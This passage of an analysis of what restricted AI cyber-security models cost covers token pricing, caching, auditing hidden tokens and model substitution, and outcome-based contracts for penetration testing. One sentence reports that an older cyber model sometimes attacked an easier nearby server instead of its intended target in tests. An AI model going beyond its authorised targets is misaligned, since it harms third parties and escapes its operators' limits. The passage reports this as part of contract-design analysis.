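That's about half the uncached $40, and it cuts the cost of the engagement from $2,000 to about $1,020. The same pattern on GPT-6 Cyber would cut the cost from $3,000 to $1,430. So a firm that organises its runs to use caching could pay less for the newer model than a firm without caching pays for the older one.

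The 90% figure is only an assumption. Caches generally work on the unchanged beginning of a prompt, so software that puts the current time at the top of each request can lose the discount entirely. A long gap between requests can also lose it, because saved text expires. TrustList reports that saving text for GPT-6 Cyber costs $25 per million tokens for 30 minutes or $50 for 12 hours. The short option pays for itself the first time the model rereads the text, and the long one the second time. If a slow network scan leaves more than 30 minutes between requests, the long option may well be cheaper.

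Anthropic's product page for Mythos 5.2 gives only a starting price, with no rates for caching or long prompts. A client comparing it with an OpenAI model should ask for those rates first, because the table of prices without caching could easily show the wrong model as cheaper.

Long prompts can cost more per token. OpenAI generally charges double the input rate and 1.5 times the output rate for an entire request if it has more than 272,000 input tokens. The page for GPT-5.6-Cyber includes this rule, but it seems to have no effect on that model, because OpenAI's developer documentation limits the model to 272,000 input tokens and the price list leaves its long-prompt rates blank.

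GPT-6 Cyber, by contrast, accepts up to 922,000 input tokens. TrustList describes the $20 and $100 prices as short-context rates, which implies that longer prompts cost more. If OpenAI uses its normal multipliers, a request with 300,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens would cost $12.75. Cutting the input to 270,000 tokens would reduce the cost to $5.90. The threshold for the higher rates applies to each request, so the example firm would avoid them if it spread its 2 million input tokens per run over, say, 40 requests of 50,000 tokens.

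Fast mode doubles the price of Mythos 5.2, to $16 and $80, and would raise the cost of an engagement to $2,400. The higher price could be worth paying if a customer allows testing only between midnight and 4 a.m., but not for a scan that can run all weekend.

OpenAI also has several smaller charges. It adds 10% for processing data in a chosen region, for models released since March, and lists a separate 10% charge for FedRAMP, the US government's security standard for cloud services. It also rents containers, isolated computers in which a model can run code, for $0.03 to $1.92 per 20 minutes depending on memory. A three-hour run costs $1.08 in the 4-gigabyte container and $17.28 in the 64-gigabyte one. Over 50 runs, the totals are $54 and $864, so a firm that picks the largest container by habit could add over 40% to its GPT-5.6-Cyber bill.

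### Why models use different amounts of tokens

Equal token use simplifies the arithmetic but is unlikely in practice. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploitation skill, with about a third of the output tokens. GPT-5.6-Cyber, by contrast, uses more output tokens because its reasoning is longer. If it needed 50% more output than the example firm assumes, an engagement would cost $2,375 instead of $2,000. Models can also divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, so the same code file may have a different token count for each model.

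Costs also vary a lot between tasks for the same model. SEC-bench's *OpenAI Codex (v0.115.0) + GPT-5.4 (xhigh)* lists what OpenAI's coding agent spent on each of 103 security tasks. Five of the tasks it solved involved type confusion, a bug in which a program treats one kind of data as another. The cheapest took 74 calls and cost $1.87, while the most expensive took 611 calls and cost $17.99. All five cost between 2.0 and 3.2 cents a call, so most of the difference comes from the number of calls. The agent produced no proof on 47 of the 103 tasks, and an agent can still spend a lot on tasks like these.

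For the example firm, then, $24 is at best an average. The firm should set a spending limit on each run well above that average, because a limit of $30 might stop precisely those long runs that were about to solve something hard.

GPT-5.6-Cyber would cost the same per engagement as Mythos 5.2 if it used 40% fewer tokens, and GPT-6 Cyber would need to use 60% fewer. A more expensive model can also justify its price by finding more. At $3,000 an engagement, GPT-6 Cyber would have to produce five accepted findings for every two from Mythos 5.2 to cost the same per finding. The two companies' benchmarks don't show whether it would. Anthropic reports CyScenarioBench scores of 61% for GPT-6 Cyber and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2, but notes that each lab's score comes from different tasks. The firm would learn more by running both models on a few test systems with known flaws and recording the token counts.

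### What discoveries have cost in practice

The largest published figure comes from OpenAI's scan of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a pipeline in which scout and analyst agents looked for flaws, and later stages confirmed them, judged whether an attacker could use them and wrote patches. One full run validated and patched 948 flaws that would let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, and the model use cost $1.2 million. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, gives the average as roughly $1,280 per flaw and reports that the agents built working exploits for all 948.

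OpenAI's figure is in the same range as the example firm's $600 to $1,875, but mostly by luck. It covers an exploit and a patch as well as the discovery, and it comes from an unreleased model. It leaves out the work of the engineers who built the pipeline and of the volunteers who have to review 948 patches.

The cost per flaw also depends on how many flaws there are to find. If OpenAI scanned the repaired kernel again for another $1.2 million and found only 95 flaws, each would cost about $12,600. A customer with well-tested systems should expect to pay more per flaw found than one whose systems have never been tested.

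Anthropic's April technical report on Mythos Preview gives an earlier example. The model found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system Anthropic describes as known primarily for its security. Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times for a total of under $20,000, and also got several dozen other findings. That's less than $20 a run, compared with $75 for the example firm at the same model's prices, so the firm's assumed runs are rather large. If "several dozen" means about 40, the average is under $500 a finding. But the findings vary widely in severity, and the 27-year-old bug could only crash a machine, whereas the Linux flaws in OpenAI's example gave an attacker control of one.

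The cost of a single successful run tends to understate what a task costs, because it leaves out failed attempts. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, describes a GPT-5.2 agent that wrote a difficult exploit for QuickJS, a small program for running JavaScript. The run took just over three hours and used 50 million tokens, at a cost of about $50. But Heelan was running four agents in parallel and puts the true cost closer to $150.

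Heelan's successful agent used nearly as many tokens as the example firm needs for an accepted finding, but cost a twelfth of what the firm would pay on Mythos 5.2. The average was only $1 per million tokens, so the model was cheap and most of the input probably came from a cache. As Heelan points out, QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, so this figure doesn't show what breaking into a browser would cost.

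### Credits and discounts

Few of the early clients paid the full list price themselves. The $100 million in Glasswing credits would pay for about 26,700 engagements like the example firm's at Mythos Preview prices, and more than 83,000 at Mythos 5.2 prices. Because credits in dollars buy more work when prices fall, a client may do better to save some for the next model if they don't expire first.

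Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, to patch flaws in widely used projects, automate that work so other projects can copy it, and try approaches that would prevent whole classes of attack. It began with a few large pilot grants, and had already donated $4 million to open-source security groups through Glasswing.

OpenAI's $1 billion commitment has to cover training, technical support and partnerships as well as model use, according to *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026). Without a breakdown, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how many tokens it would buy.

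US public bodies have a firmer offer. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes an agreement with the federal purchasing agency that runs from October 2026 to the end of 2028. Federal, state, local and tribal governments pay half price for usage, with no minimum commitment and without the usual licence fee of $15 per user per month. OpenAI also approves every verified government body for Blue at half the standard price.

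Red isn't discounted, so a city's security team that did the example firm's 50 runs on GPT-5.6-Cyber would pay the full $2,000. OpenAI may not want to subsidise offensive work, or a specialised model may cost more to run for a small group. The discount on Blue gives public bodies a reason to do as much as they can there.

The example firm is a commercial company and probably doesn't qualify for any of this, but some of its customers might. A community bank with subsidised access could ask why it should pay the firm list prices for model use, so the firm would be wise to show that cost separately in its quotes.

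### Checking the number of tokens

Each response from the provider comes with a count of the tokens used. A client can save these counts, apply the formula and compare the total with the invoice. This will catch an expired credit or a cached token billed at the full rate, but not a wrong count, because the counts come from the provider.

Most of the output a client pays for may be hidden. Before answering, a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, which providers usually hide or summarise so that competitors can't copy them. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI and Google documentation that shows they charge for the tokens in these steps as output. In measurements of OpenAI's models, *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) found that hidden tokens often outnumbered answer tokens by more than ten to one.

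If hidden output tokens outnumbered visible ones ten to one, about 182,000 of the 200,000 output tokens in the example firm's run would be hidden. On GPT-5.6-Cyber they would cost $13.64, about a third of the run's $40 total. Over a year, the firm would pay nearly $41,000 for hidden tokens.

Even visible text can be overcounted, because a word can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Damascus", which a model might produce as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". A dishonest provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word. The paper models the provider as earning revenue on the tokens it reports but bearing the cost of the tokens it generates, so the revenue from the extra tokens is almost all profit.

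Publishing the probability of each token would make overcharging harder, since an implausible split would stand out. The paper proves that a provider then can't expect to find the longest plausible split efficiently, but the provider can overcharge without finding the longest one. A quick method in the paper found longer splits that still looked plausible, and in tests with Llama, Gemma and Ministral models the extra revenue was greater than the cost of running it. This shows that overcharging can be profitable, but not that any company does it.

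The paper proposes charging by the character as a remedy, since anyone can count characters. If tokens average four characters, $75 per million tokens becomes $18.75 per million characters, and the provider gains nothing by splitting a word differently. The provider's margin would vary from token to token, but the paper shows how to keep the average the same. The remedy is incomplete for restricted models, because a client can't count the characters in hidden reasoning.

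*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) takes a statistical approach. For each response, an auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average for that text and subtracts this from the number reported to get the difference, E. The auditor keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it after each response by (1 + λE), where λ is a small number that sets how strongly each response counts.

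If the provider is honest, the differences average out and the score doesn't tend to rise. By a standard result in probability, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. If the provider always reports two tokens too many and λ is 0.05, the score grows by 10% with each response and passes 20 after 32 responses. An auditor would therefore detect small but persistent overcharging quickly. But to make the estimate, the auditor needs the model's token probabilities, which Anthropic or OpenAI would have to supply.

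For hidden tokens, *CoIn* (2025) proposes that a trusted third party check both their number and whether their content is relevant to the task. The second check matters because a provider could pad the reasoning with filler and then count it accurately. In the best case, the method detected inflated counts 94.7% of the time, but that rate doesn't show how often it would wrongly accuse an honest provider. The provider also has to give the third party access.

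*Predictive Auditing* avoids some of this dependence by estimating how long the hidden reasoning should have been and comparing the estimate with the bill. This method seems best suited to spotting large and repeated excesses. One expensive run is weak evidence of overbilling because the cost of security work varies so much. SEC-bench tasks varied almost tenfold in cost, even with the same agent and the same kind of bug.

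### Checking which model answered

A provider could also send a request to a cheaper model and charge the better model's price. Anthropic sends some Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8, but it tells the user each time.

A notice of a model switch works well for a person reading a chat, but an automated run may go through hundreds of steps with nobody watching. The client therefore needs each response's record to include the model's name in a form its software can read. If no flaws are found in a payment system, it matters which model ran the test, because a weaker model may miss flaws that a stronger one would find. The contract should also state which price applies after a switch. Mythos clients should ask whether a blocked request ends there or goes to a weaker model.

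Undisclosed switching is much harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines the problem as deciding from responses alone whether they come from the advertised model or another, such as a smaller one in the same family. A useful test rarely flags an honest provider, rarely misses a switch, and still works when the provider tries to evade it.

Substitution is hardest to detect when a provider sends only some requests to another model. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for this by measuring how surprising each response would be if the advertised model had written it. Ordinary settings, such as how much randomness the provider allows, shift all the responses together, while responses from another model remain individually unusual whatever the setting. The evaluation covered 143,955 responses, 26 honest services and six substitute models. When competing methods allowed for these settings,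 they had no power to detect a 10% substitution rate with 200 requests.

The honest services were running Qwen and Gemma, which anyone can download and use to calculate how surprising a response is. A client can't do this with Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber, because only the providers and their hosts have those models.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) covers a situation closer to a restricted client's. Its method tries to identify the model from the reasoning summaries that a closed service shows its users, with help from an auditor. According to the paper, methods based only on output or style often fail against realistic substitution. The summary-based method depends on the provider continuing to show summaries.

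Without such help, the example firm can keep a set of 20 practice targets and run them every week. Suppose the right model normally solves 18 and a weaker one solves nine. A complete switch to the weaker model would be obvious. If the provider sent it only one request in ten, the expected score would fall from 18 to about 17, a drop that often happens by chance. Detecting that would take far more tests than a firm this size could justify, or access to the provider's records.

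## Choosing whether to pay by token, task or result

A client that buys tokens pays for every run, including those that find nothing. Sellers of AI work also charge a fixed fee for each scan or test, an outcome price that the buyer owes only when the seller delivers an agreed result, or a base fee plus a smaller charge for each result. Clients of the restricted models don't have this choice yet. Anthropic and OpenAI publish only token prices for them, and as far as the public record shows, nobody sells restricted access by result.

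| Unit of charge | Who bears the cost of failed runs | What the seller is rewarded for |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Buyer | Using more tokens |
| Fixed fee per scan or test | Seller, though the buyer still pays if the whole test finds nothing | Finishing the test cheaply |
| Fee per accepted result | Seller | Getting as many results as possible through the agreed check |
| Base fee plus results | Both | Winning the job, then finding more, but with less at stake |

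A client that tests systems for its own customers can pay for the model in one unit and charge those customers in another. If the example firm buys tokens for Mythos 5.2 and charges its customers per accepted finding, Anthropic earns $1,200 from each engagement whether or not the firm finds anything, and the firm bears the loss when it doesn't.

### Outcome prices in customer support

Most experience with outcome pricing comes from customer-service chatbots, whose sellers charge for each "resolution". The definitions of that word are worth reading closely.

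Fin, the support agent made by the software company Intercom, costs $0.99 per resolution. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that Intercom charges the fee if the customer confirms the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. A customer who gives up in annoyance therefore counts as a resolution, unless Fin detects the annoyance and passes the conversation to a person. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help.

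As of March 2025, Zendesk listed a price of $1.50 for each resolution bought in advance and $2 for each additional one. On 18 May 2026 it introduced a stricter definition of a resolution. Zendesk now waits 72 hours for any follow-up, then has a language model read the conversation and judge whether it met the customer's request. Zendesk charges only for conversations that pass. Buyers have to ask its sales staff for the current price, but they can check the charges ticket by ticket.

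Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists a charge of $2 per conversation, whether or not it resolves the customer's issue. Since July 2026, Salesforce has also offered a charge of $2 per resolution by its Help Agent product. Salesforce reports that AI agents on its own help site resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries. At that rate, $2 per conversation works out at about $2.86 per resolution, compared with $2 for Help Agent.

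Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* gives the formal definition of success, which came from a Salesforce executive. The session must have at least two turns of messages, and the user's last feedback can't be explicitly negative. A request for a human also rules out success, unless the user's last feedback was explicitly positive. Silence counts as success after two hours in a text chat or 10 minutes on the phone. If a buyer disputes a charge, Salesforce can supply the full transcripts.

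| Seller | Price per resolution | Is silence enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | Yes, unless the customer returns |
| Zendesk | $1.50 or $2 on the 2025 list | No, a language model must also approve |
| Salesforce Help Agent | $2 | Yes, after two hours or 10 minutes |

The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* argues that neither silence nor an automated check can show whether a shopper was satisfied or quietly went to a competitor. Zendesk's check reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the language model reads only the conversation. The problem is worse in security work, because when a penetration test misses a flaw, the customer has no reason to complain until somebody breaks in.

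Even in the easier markets, few buyers have switched to paying by result. According to CIO Dive, the research firm Gartner reports that 19% of services buyers use outcome-based arrangements and projects that fewer than 25% of technology services contracts will use them through 2031.

### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI has publicly endorsed outcome-based pricing. In January, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, predicted in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that such pricing would emerge as AI moved into fields such as drug discovery and energy. Fortune (2026) reported in July that she had advised other finance chiefs to judge AI by the work it completes.

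There is less evidence of actual deals. The Next Web's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* relays a report by The Information that a few large customers pay only for completed jobs, such as a support request handled from start to finish. OpenAI hasn't announced this, and the prices and terms are unknown. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* dates the report to 30 August and attributes it to one source.

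OpenAI's Presence, a managed service for running AI agents inside large companies, could accommodate such deals, because OpenAI agrees on success criteria with each customer and prices each deployment separately. None of these sources mentions cybersecurity, and it is much easier to define when a support request is finished than when a search for unknown flaws is.

### How security firms charge for AI testing

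Firms that sell AI penetration tests have experimented more with pricing than the model providers have. Some charge a fixed fee. SecureLayer7's *BugDazz Autonomous* lists $3,500 for a test of a small web application, including a retest, and Strix's *Pricing* lists fees from $1,000. In November 2025, XBOW launched an on-demand test starting at $6,000, but it now advertises usage-based pricing that it sets for each customer.

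Amazon Web Services bills its Continuum penetration tests by machine time, at $50 per "task-hour", and adds up the hours of all the tasks that run in parallel. In one of its examples, a test of a shopping site takes four hours but uses 24 task-hours, so it costs $1,200. For the buyer, this is much like paying for tokens, because the bill depends on how much work is done rather than what the test finds.

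Several firms charge nothing when a test fails to find anything. They differ on how serious a finding has to be:

- Aikido charges $4,000 for a standard test and guarantees "a validated finding". As worded, the guarantee sets no minimum severity, so a minor flaw might be enough to trigger the fee.
- Ethiack charges only if it finds an exploitable flaw that scores at least 4.0 on CVSS, a common 10-point scale of severity. One version of the offer costs €8,000.
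- DeepStrike agrees a price in advance and waives it if there are no "meaningful" vulnerabilities, a word it interprets in good faith.
- CodeAnt AI bills for proven critical flaws. Sood, in *The Penetration Test You Only Pay For*, sums up the rule as "no working exploit, no payment".

All four descriptions come from the sellers, and none shows how often a customer has paid nothing. Ethiack says it expects to find something almost every time. If it is right, the guarantee costs it very little, and the offer is close to an ordinary fixed fee.

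Bug bounties are an older form of paying by result. A company promises a reward to the first person who reports a valid flaw, and usually pays more for more serious flaws. Researchers bear the whole cost of searches that find nothing or that find a flaw someone else has already reported. The company has to read all the bad reports, and a model can now write a plausible one in seconds.

The providers' own security tools aren't priced like any of these examples. Claude Security requires an Enterprise plan, on which Anthropic charges a fee per user and bills every token at standard rates. Anthropic doesn't charge by result, though it already has much of the information it would need to do so, because Claude Security records whether a user dismissed a finding as false or fixed it with a merged code change. OpenAI hasn't announced a price per result for Codex Security either.

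AWS comes closer with a second Continuum product, which finds and fixes flaws in code. It charges $200 a month per million lines of code (less for very large codebases) and $10 per "inference unit", a bundle of model use. AWS picks the models, so the buyer doesn't have to arrange access to them. It calls them frontier cyber models but doesn't name them. In the smallest example, 100 vulnerabilities use 100 units and the month costs $1,200. The buyer pays for units whether or not a vulnerability proves real, and a harder one may need more than one unit, so the average of $12 per vulnerability in this example is not a fixed price.

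### Hidden effort and risk

A buyer usually can't see how hard a seller worked, so a seller on a fixed fee can do less and blame bad luck for the outcome. Economists call this moral hazard. Paying by result gives the seller a reason to work, but results also depend on luck, and a seller who dislikes risk will charge extra for taking it on. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) analyses this trade-off and shows that a contract should also use any other signal of the seller's effort. For a penetration test, a record of the runs is such a signal, and it is useful even if the price depends mainly on findings.

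Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, work out how strongly pay should depend on results. With a single task, the seller should receive this share of each extra dollar of measured value:

**Share = 1 ÷ (1 + r × c × v)**

Here r is the seller's dislike of risk, c is how steeply the cost of extra effort rises, and v is how much the result varies through luck. If the three multiply to 1, the seller's share should be half. If r is close to zero, the share is close to 1, so nearly all the pay should depend on results.

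A provider with thousands of clients should have a low r because one fruitless engagement makes little difference to it, while the same engagement might leave a testing firm with two employees struggling to pay their wages. On risk alone, the provider should carry more of the uncertainty than the firm, but today's token prices put more of it on the firm.

Most jobs include several tasks, and some are much easier to measure than others. In the same paper, Holmström and Milgrom give the example of teachers paid according to test scores, who may neglect everything the tests leave out. When tasks compete for the seller's attention, a fixed fee can be best even if one task is easy to measure. In security testing, a buyer can count findings, but it is much harder to measure whether the tester stayed within the authorised systems, kept the exploits secure, and searched the difficult parts of the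 code.

Eden Saig, Ohad Einav and Inbal Talgam-Cohen (2024) apply contract theory to language models in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*. They propose tying payment to an automated quality check to stop a provider from quietly switching to a cheaper model.

Suppose a strong model costs the provider $24 per job and passes the check 80% of the time, while a weak one costs $6 and passes 30% of the time. The buyer pays a fee F for each pass. The provider earns more with the strong model only if 0.8F − 24 is greater than 0.3F − 6, which means F must be more than $36. At $36, the buyer pays an average of $28.80 per job for work that costs the provider $24. The buyer pays the extra $4.80 because it can't see which model did the job.

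In practice, a buyer doesn't know the provider's costs. The paper therefore designs contracts that work across a range of possible costs, and finds the best ones by treating the problem as a statistical test of which model wrote the text. In trials with existing benchmarks, these contracts cost only slightly more than contracts written with full knowledge of the costs. The method needs a check that a computer can run, so it suits testing whether a patch stops an exploit and passes the existing tests, but not judging whether any serious flaws remain.

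### The lowest viable price

A seller that charges per accepted finding has to recover at least the cost of each one, and a margin raises the price further:

**Price per finding = cost ÷ (expected findings × (1 − margin))**

On Mythos 5.2, the example firm breaks even at $600 per finding and needs $750 for a 20% margin. A provider selling results directly could charge less, because running the model presumably costs it less than the list price.

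The firm will average two findings, but the number will vary each time. If flaws turn up independently, the number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for such counts. The chance of finding none is then e⁻², or 13.5%.

| Accepted findings | Share of engagements | Revenue at $750 each | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | $0 | −$1,200 |
| 1 | 27.1% | $750 | −$450 |
| 2 | 27.1% | $1,500 | $300 |
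| 3 | 18.0% | $2,250 | $1,050 |
| 4 or more | 14.3% | $3,000 or more | $1,800 or more |

The firm loses money on 41% of its engagements, and about eight of the 60 each year bring in nothing. Over the whole year, however, it has only about a 1% chance of a loss, because it needs 96 findings to cover its $72,000 bill and expects 120.

Under an all-or-nothing fee like Ethiack's, the firm would have to charge about $1,735 for every engagement with at least one accepted finding to earn the same $1,500 on average.

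These calculations understate the seller's risk because they treat all customers alike. Suppose instead that half the customers have well-kept systems with an average of 0.5 findings and the other half have an average of 3.5. The overall average is still two, but the seller now earns nothing on 32% of engagements.

The problem gets worse if customers can guess which half they are in, as many could from previous test reports. If the firm offers a choice between $750 per finding and a fixed fee of $1,500, a customer with a well-kept system picks the price per finding and expects to pay $375. A customer with a neglected system picks the fixed fee, because paying per finding would cost it $2,625 on average. Only customers with few findings then pay per finding. The firm would need to charge them $2,400 per finding to break even, and few would accept that price.

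Staff time also raises the price. If a tester spends an hour checking each of the 20 candidate findings at $100 an hour, the engagement costs $2,000 more. The cost per accepted finding rises from $600 to $1,600, and the price with a 20% margin rises from $750 to $2,000. Two findings would then cost the customer $4,000, the same as Aikido's standard test, though that match depends on the assumed hour per finding and hourly wage.

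### What paying for findings encourages

A flat fee per finding encourages the firm to look for trivial bugs. If it used its 50 runs to look for outdated settings and had ten minor findings accepted, it would earn $7,500, compared with $1,500 for two serious flaws that took the same number of runs. It would also earn more by reporting one fault that affects six pages of a website as six findings.

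The price per finding also determines when the seller stops looking. At $750 per finding, another $24 run is worthwhile only if it has at least a 3.2% chance of producing an accepted finding. The example firm averages 4%, so it keeps going. In a system that others have already tested thoroughly, the chance might be 1%, and the firm would expect to lose money by continuing, even though a remaining flaw could be serious. Token pricing has the opposite fault, because the provider earns money from every further run, even one with almost no chance of finding anything.

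A seller paid by result earns nothing when the code is clean, even though a careful search that finds no flaws can be what the customer wanted. A hospital about to connect a new records system, for example, would gladly pay for that reassurance. Ethiack supplies a compliance report whatever the result, and DeepStrike also provides its full assessment free of charge. Both companies have to recover the cost of this work from customers with worse security.

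Paying for exploits is riskier than paying for bugs. CodeAnt's rule protects buyers from false alarms, because a working exploit is hard to dispute. But it also gives the seller a reason to build an exploit for every flaw, even when a crash report or a failed test would be enough proof, and someone then has to store those exploits safely. The seller may also be tempted to attack an easier server nearby instead of the intended one. OpenAI's older cyber model sometimes did this in tests, and a contract that paid for whatever the model broke into would reward it.

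A provider that charged by result would have a financial reason to loosen its safety filters. When a classifier wrongly blocks a run today, the client loses time and perhaps some tokens. If Anthropic were paid per finding, it would lose revenue with every block, justified or not. Token pricing also creates this incentive, since a blocked run uses fewer tokens, but the incentive is weaker because the provider loses a few dollars of usage rather than a $750 finding.

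### Who sees the results

Billing by token only requires a provider to count tokens, while billing by result requires it to know what the results were. In this field, the results are descriptions of how to break into someone's systems. Collecting them fits badly with zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement in which the provider doesn't store prompts and responses after processing them. Salesforce can settle a dispute by producing transcripts of a chat about a late delivery, but few banks would want anyone to produce a list of their unpatched flaws.

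The client could report only the number of accepted findings, but it would save $750 for each one it left out. A neutral party could confirm the count without passing on the details. The cost of that check makes sense for large contracts but probably not for a $1,500 engagement.

Customers of a testing firm have a similar temptation, because they have to read a finding before they can accept it, and by then they know what to fix. A dishonest customer could claim to have known about the flaw already. Ethiack asks customers to declare known flaws when they sign up, a sensible precaution that takes little effort. It also promises to hand over its findings even if the customer doesn't pay, because it considers withholding them unethical. CodeAnt charges only if the customer agrees that a finding is critical, so it depends on its customers' honesty.

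### Bands, caps, base fees and patches

Severity bands address the problem of trivial bugs by setting little or no fee for them. Suppose the example firm's 120 accepted findings a year consist of 60 low, 36 medium, 20 high and four critical. It could charge nothing for the low ones, $500 for each medium, $2,500 for each high and $5,500 for each critical, and still take in $90,000. But only 60 findings would earn a fee, an average of one per engagement, so the share of engagements that earn the firm nothing would rise from 13.5% to 37%.

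Bands also lead buyers and sellers to dispute the score. Under Ethiack's offer, the entire fee depends on the difference between a 3.9 and a 4.0. Splitting the fee into several smaller steps would put less money at stake in each dispute, and someone other than the seller should decide the final score.

A cap on billable findings protects the customer from a very large bill and adds little to the price. If the firm charges for at most four findings per engagement, it can earn the same on average by raising its price per finding from $750 to about $780. But the firm then has no financial reason to look for a fifth. A customer with neglected systems probably has more than four flaws, so it would do better with a higher cap or a price that falls with each additional finding.

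A base fee reduces the seller's risk the most. Fin, for example, has a base fee of $49 a month when it works with other companies' help desks. That includes 50 resolutions, and each further one costs $0.99. The example firm could charge $900 per engagement plus $300 per accepted finding and earn the same average as before.

| Contract | No findings | Two findings | Six findings | Engagements at a loss |
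|---|---|---|---|---|
| $750 per finding | $0 | $1,500 | $4,500 | 41% |
| $900 plus $300 per finding | $900 | $1,500 | $2,700 | 13.5% |
| Fixed fee of $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 | None |

The lower charge per finding gives the firm less reason to search. At $300, another $24 run pays for itself only if it has an 8% chance of success, twice the firm's average, so a firm that cared only about money would collect the base fee and barely run the model. The contract therefore has to require a minimum amount of work, such as 50 runs spread over named systems, and the customer needs records that prove the firm did it. This applies Holmström's point about extra signals.

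Paying per verified patch comes closest to what a defender wants. The security company AppSecAI charges only when the customer accepts a fix and merges it into its code, according to SalesTechStar's *AppSecAI Ties Revenue to Results with Launch of ‘Pay Per Validated Fix’* (2026). The vendor doesn't have to build an exploit to earn the fee, and a customer is unlikely to merge a fix for a bug that doesn't exist. This arrangement suits code scanning better than penetration testing, where the tester often doesn't see the source code.

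It also makes the seller's income depend on whether customers fix the problems it finds. If customers fix only half of the accepted findings, the example firm has to charge $1,500 per fix to earn as much as it would from charging $750 per accepted finding. It could instead charge $375 on acceptance and another $750 once a retest confirms the fix. This would bring in the same average amount per finding, including some income from customers who never make the fix. Making the second payment due after a deadline, such as 90 days, even if the problem remained unfixed would stop customers from delaying repairs to postpone payment. Customers of another firm, VerifiedThreat, can earn credits for fixing problems because those who do so cost less to monitor, its co-founder told CIO Dive.

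The example firm's most workable option is probably to keep buying tokens and charge its customers a base fee with severity bands. It could charge $900 for at least 50 runs, then $200 for each medium finding, $1,000 for each high one and $2,200 for each critical one. With the mix of findings above, the total charge again averages $1,500 per engagement, and the firm loses $300 instead of $1,200 on an engagement with no chargeable findings. The base fee should cover the cost of checking candidates, because the firm's staff spend that time whether or not a candidate is confirmed.

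## Deciding when a security finding counts as delivered

On 5 November 2026, Anthropic emailed a list of 45 reported security vulnerabilities to the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. *curl on OSS-Scanner*, by lead maintainer Daniel Stenberg, says the maintainers agreed that five were vulnerabilities, called another 36 "just bugs" and decided that three were not even bugs. Following the advice in the remaining report would have created the flaw it warned about.

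curl paid nothing for this scan. At the example firm's $750 per finding, though, the bill would have been $33,750 for every vulnerability reported, $30,750 for every real bug, or $3,750 for every vulnerability the maintainers confirmed. A contract that pays by result therefore needs an acceptance test, a fixed series of checks that a candidate finding must pass before anyone owes money for it. The same test works whether the seller is a model provider or a testing firm.

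### Reproducing the flaw and removing duplicates

The seller should first reproduce the flaw in an isolated copy of the system, where a failed attempt can't do damage. The buyer needs the exact software version, the input or script that triggers the flaw, and the result to look for, such as a crash. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits this step with making AI bug reports usable. Earlier models produced too many false alarms, but newer ones can write and run a test case for each suspected bug and drop any they can't reproduce.

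The parties must also agree on what the seller may change during the test. Some of the Firefox bugs let an attacker escape the sandbox, the restricted process that displays web pages. To test for them, Mozilla let the model alter Firefox's code, but only the code that runs inside the sandbox, because the attacker in this scenario already controls that code. Without such a limit, a seller could disable a protection and report its absence as a flaw.

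The next check is for duplicates. A sensible rule is to count two findings as one if a single change fixes both. Even the finder can miss duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered some of its published totals in November after discovering that many of its reported findings duplicated its other findings.

A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document, could help when a buyer claims to have already known about a flaw. Anthropic's dashboard publishes a hash of the full report for each finding. Nobody can work out the report from the hash, but anyone who later receives the report can check that it matches. Similarly, a buyer could give the seller a hash of its list of known flaws before the test, then reveal the relevant entry if a dispute arose. This would prove that the entry was on the list at the time, but not that the flaw is real.

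### CVE numbers and severity scores

A CVE number is a poor unit for billing. It identifies a flaw in the public catalogue but doesn't indicate its severity, and CVE numbers don't always match findings one to one. Mozilla put 154 of the bugs it fixed in Firefox 150 under one CVE number, while Anthropic's dashboard lists two CVE numbers for a single finding in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program.

A flaw's CVSS score, out of 10, combines answers to fixed questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether they need an account, and how much data or control they gain. Scores are medium from 4.0, high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0. The contract should name the CVSS version, because the formula has changed. It should also specify whether the score accounts for the buyer's own setup, since a flaw that scores 9.8 on a public server matters far less on a test machine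 with no network connection.

Some software makers use their own severity scales. Mozilla rates a bug high if normal browsing can trigger it and the crash has dangerous symptoms, such as the program using memory it has already released. It generally doesn't build an exploit to find out whether an attacker could use the bug, which saves time and avoids creating dangerous code. Mozilla reserves "critical" for bugs that are already public or that attackers are known to be using, so a contract that pays a higher fee for critical findings would almost never pay it if it used Mozilla's scale.

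### Having a person confirm the finding

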